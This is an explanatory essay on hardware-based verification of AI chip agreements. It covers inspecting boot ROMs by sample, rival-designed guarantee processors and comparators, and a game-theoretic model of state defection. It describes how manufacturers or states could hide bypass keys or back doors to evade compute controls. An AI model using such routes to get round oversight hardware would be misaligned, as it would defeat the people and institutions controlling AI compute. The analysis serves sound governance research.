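The better method is to read the boot ROM and fuses under a microscope, without relying on the chip to report its own contents. This destroys the chip, so inspectors can do it only to a sample. If the manufacturer had substituted the hash in 1% of a large shipment, examining 300 random chips would find at least one altered chip about 95% of the time. If it had done so in 0.1%, the chance would be only 26%. A second key in the boot ROM would be in every chip, so one careful examination could find it, provided the inspectors recognised what they were seeing.

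Aarne and Petrie would also assign finished devices to customers at random. Suppose a manufacturer altered 1,000 devices out of a million, hoping to send them all to one government. If that government received 100,000 devices at random, it would get only about 100 of the altered ones and wouldn't know which they were, unless the devices had some hidden way to identify themselves.

### A processor that rivals design together

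States could take the signature check away from the GPU's designer and give it to a separate processor that they had designed themselves. Much of flexHEG depends on this idea. Baker and colleagues point out that improving the security of an AI chip can delay the whole product or make it slower, and that vendors resist both. A separate processor avoids this problem because it can be slow, simple and years old.

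Aarne and Petrie describe two ways to build a processor that rival states could both trust. The rivals could design a single processor together, with each side able to question every circuit. If they couldn't cooperate that closely, each of two blocs could make its own processor to the same specification, and the device would work only while their outputs matched. A back door in one processor would be useless unless the other had the same back door. Countries outside the two blocs could also rely on the device, as long as the blocs did not collude. Duplicating the security parts might raise their cost from 5% to 10% of the device's total cost.

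The two-processor version still needs a comparator to check the outputs against each other, and whoever designed it could make it ignore a mismatch. A comparator is much simpler than a processor, so both sides could examine it thoroughly. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting it inside several nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc. As with several signing units in one server, the extra processor also adds a risk of sabotage, because either bloc could lock the device by making its own processor give a different answer.

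Another suggestion is for each bloc to make the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be hard to break. This may work for a passive box. Aarne and Petrie reject it for the guarantee processor, because a bloc that designed its rival's processor could hide a way in it to restrict the rival's chips.

A jointly designed guarantee processor is the best of these remedies, because no single company or state would have designed the check. Publishing the design, proving the signature checker correct and physically inspecting samples would support it. But the joint design wouldn't remove any hidden functions from the GPU beside it, which Nvidia would still design. The guarantee processor could limit their effects by controlling the GPU's connections and repeating some of its calculations.

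### When only one side can break the rules

A bypass does more damage if chips enforce the rules than if they only report on compliance, because the cheating state escapes the limits while its rivals remain subject to them. This is why Aarne and Petrie expect agreements without enforcement to be more stable.

In their two-state model, staying in the agreement is worth 1, winning an uncontrolled race is worth U(W), and defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and P(W | D) is the chance that the first state to defect wins. The agreement is stable if defecting is worth less than staying:

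U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

With the paper's values of 1.5 for U(W) and 0.1 for P(doom), the limit on the first defector's chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%. That chance may be close to 50% if the other side detects the violation quickly, but a bypass that works on every chip at once could raise it above the limit.

If P(doom) is high enough, the agreement is stable even when the first defector is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie print the threshold as 1 / U(W), but their own inequality gives 1 − 1 / U(W). With U(W) at 1.5, P(doom) must exceed 33%, not 67%. The correction helps their case, since fear of a catastrophe would hold the agreement together at a lower level of risk.

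The model treats the two states as equals, but a chip's designer is usually subject to only one of them. Suppose an American company designed the chips and Washington could order it to reveal a hidden bypass. Washington's chance of winning after defecting might be 85%, which would make defection worth about 1.15 to it. If Beijing's chance was 50%, defection would be worth only 0.68 to Beijing. Only Washington would then have a reason to break the agreement. Beijing's officials could work this out before signing, and they might refuse to join even if no bypass existed, because they couldn't rule one out.

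Aarne and Petrie expect a state that has to tamper with chips one by one to gain its advantage slowly, which gives its rivals time to notice. They worry more about a software or firmware flaw that can be exploited on large numbers of devices. A designer's hidden key would also work at that scale, because every chip of the model has the same boot ROM.

The values are guesses, and some of the simplifications favour stability. In the model, defeat by a rival is as bad as a catastrophe that destroys both sides, though Aarne and Petrie admit that states would probably prefer defeat. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit of 74% would fall to about 68%.

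Under an agreement that only verifies compliance, both states keep large numbers of unrestricted chips. If one state defects, both can immediately use those chips for whatever the agreement prohibited. Aarne and Petrie warn that this could start an extremely fast and dangerous race. They add that the danger might itself discourage a state from defecting, since a higher chance of AI catastrophe makes defection less valuable.
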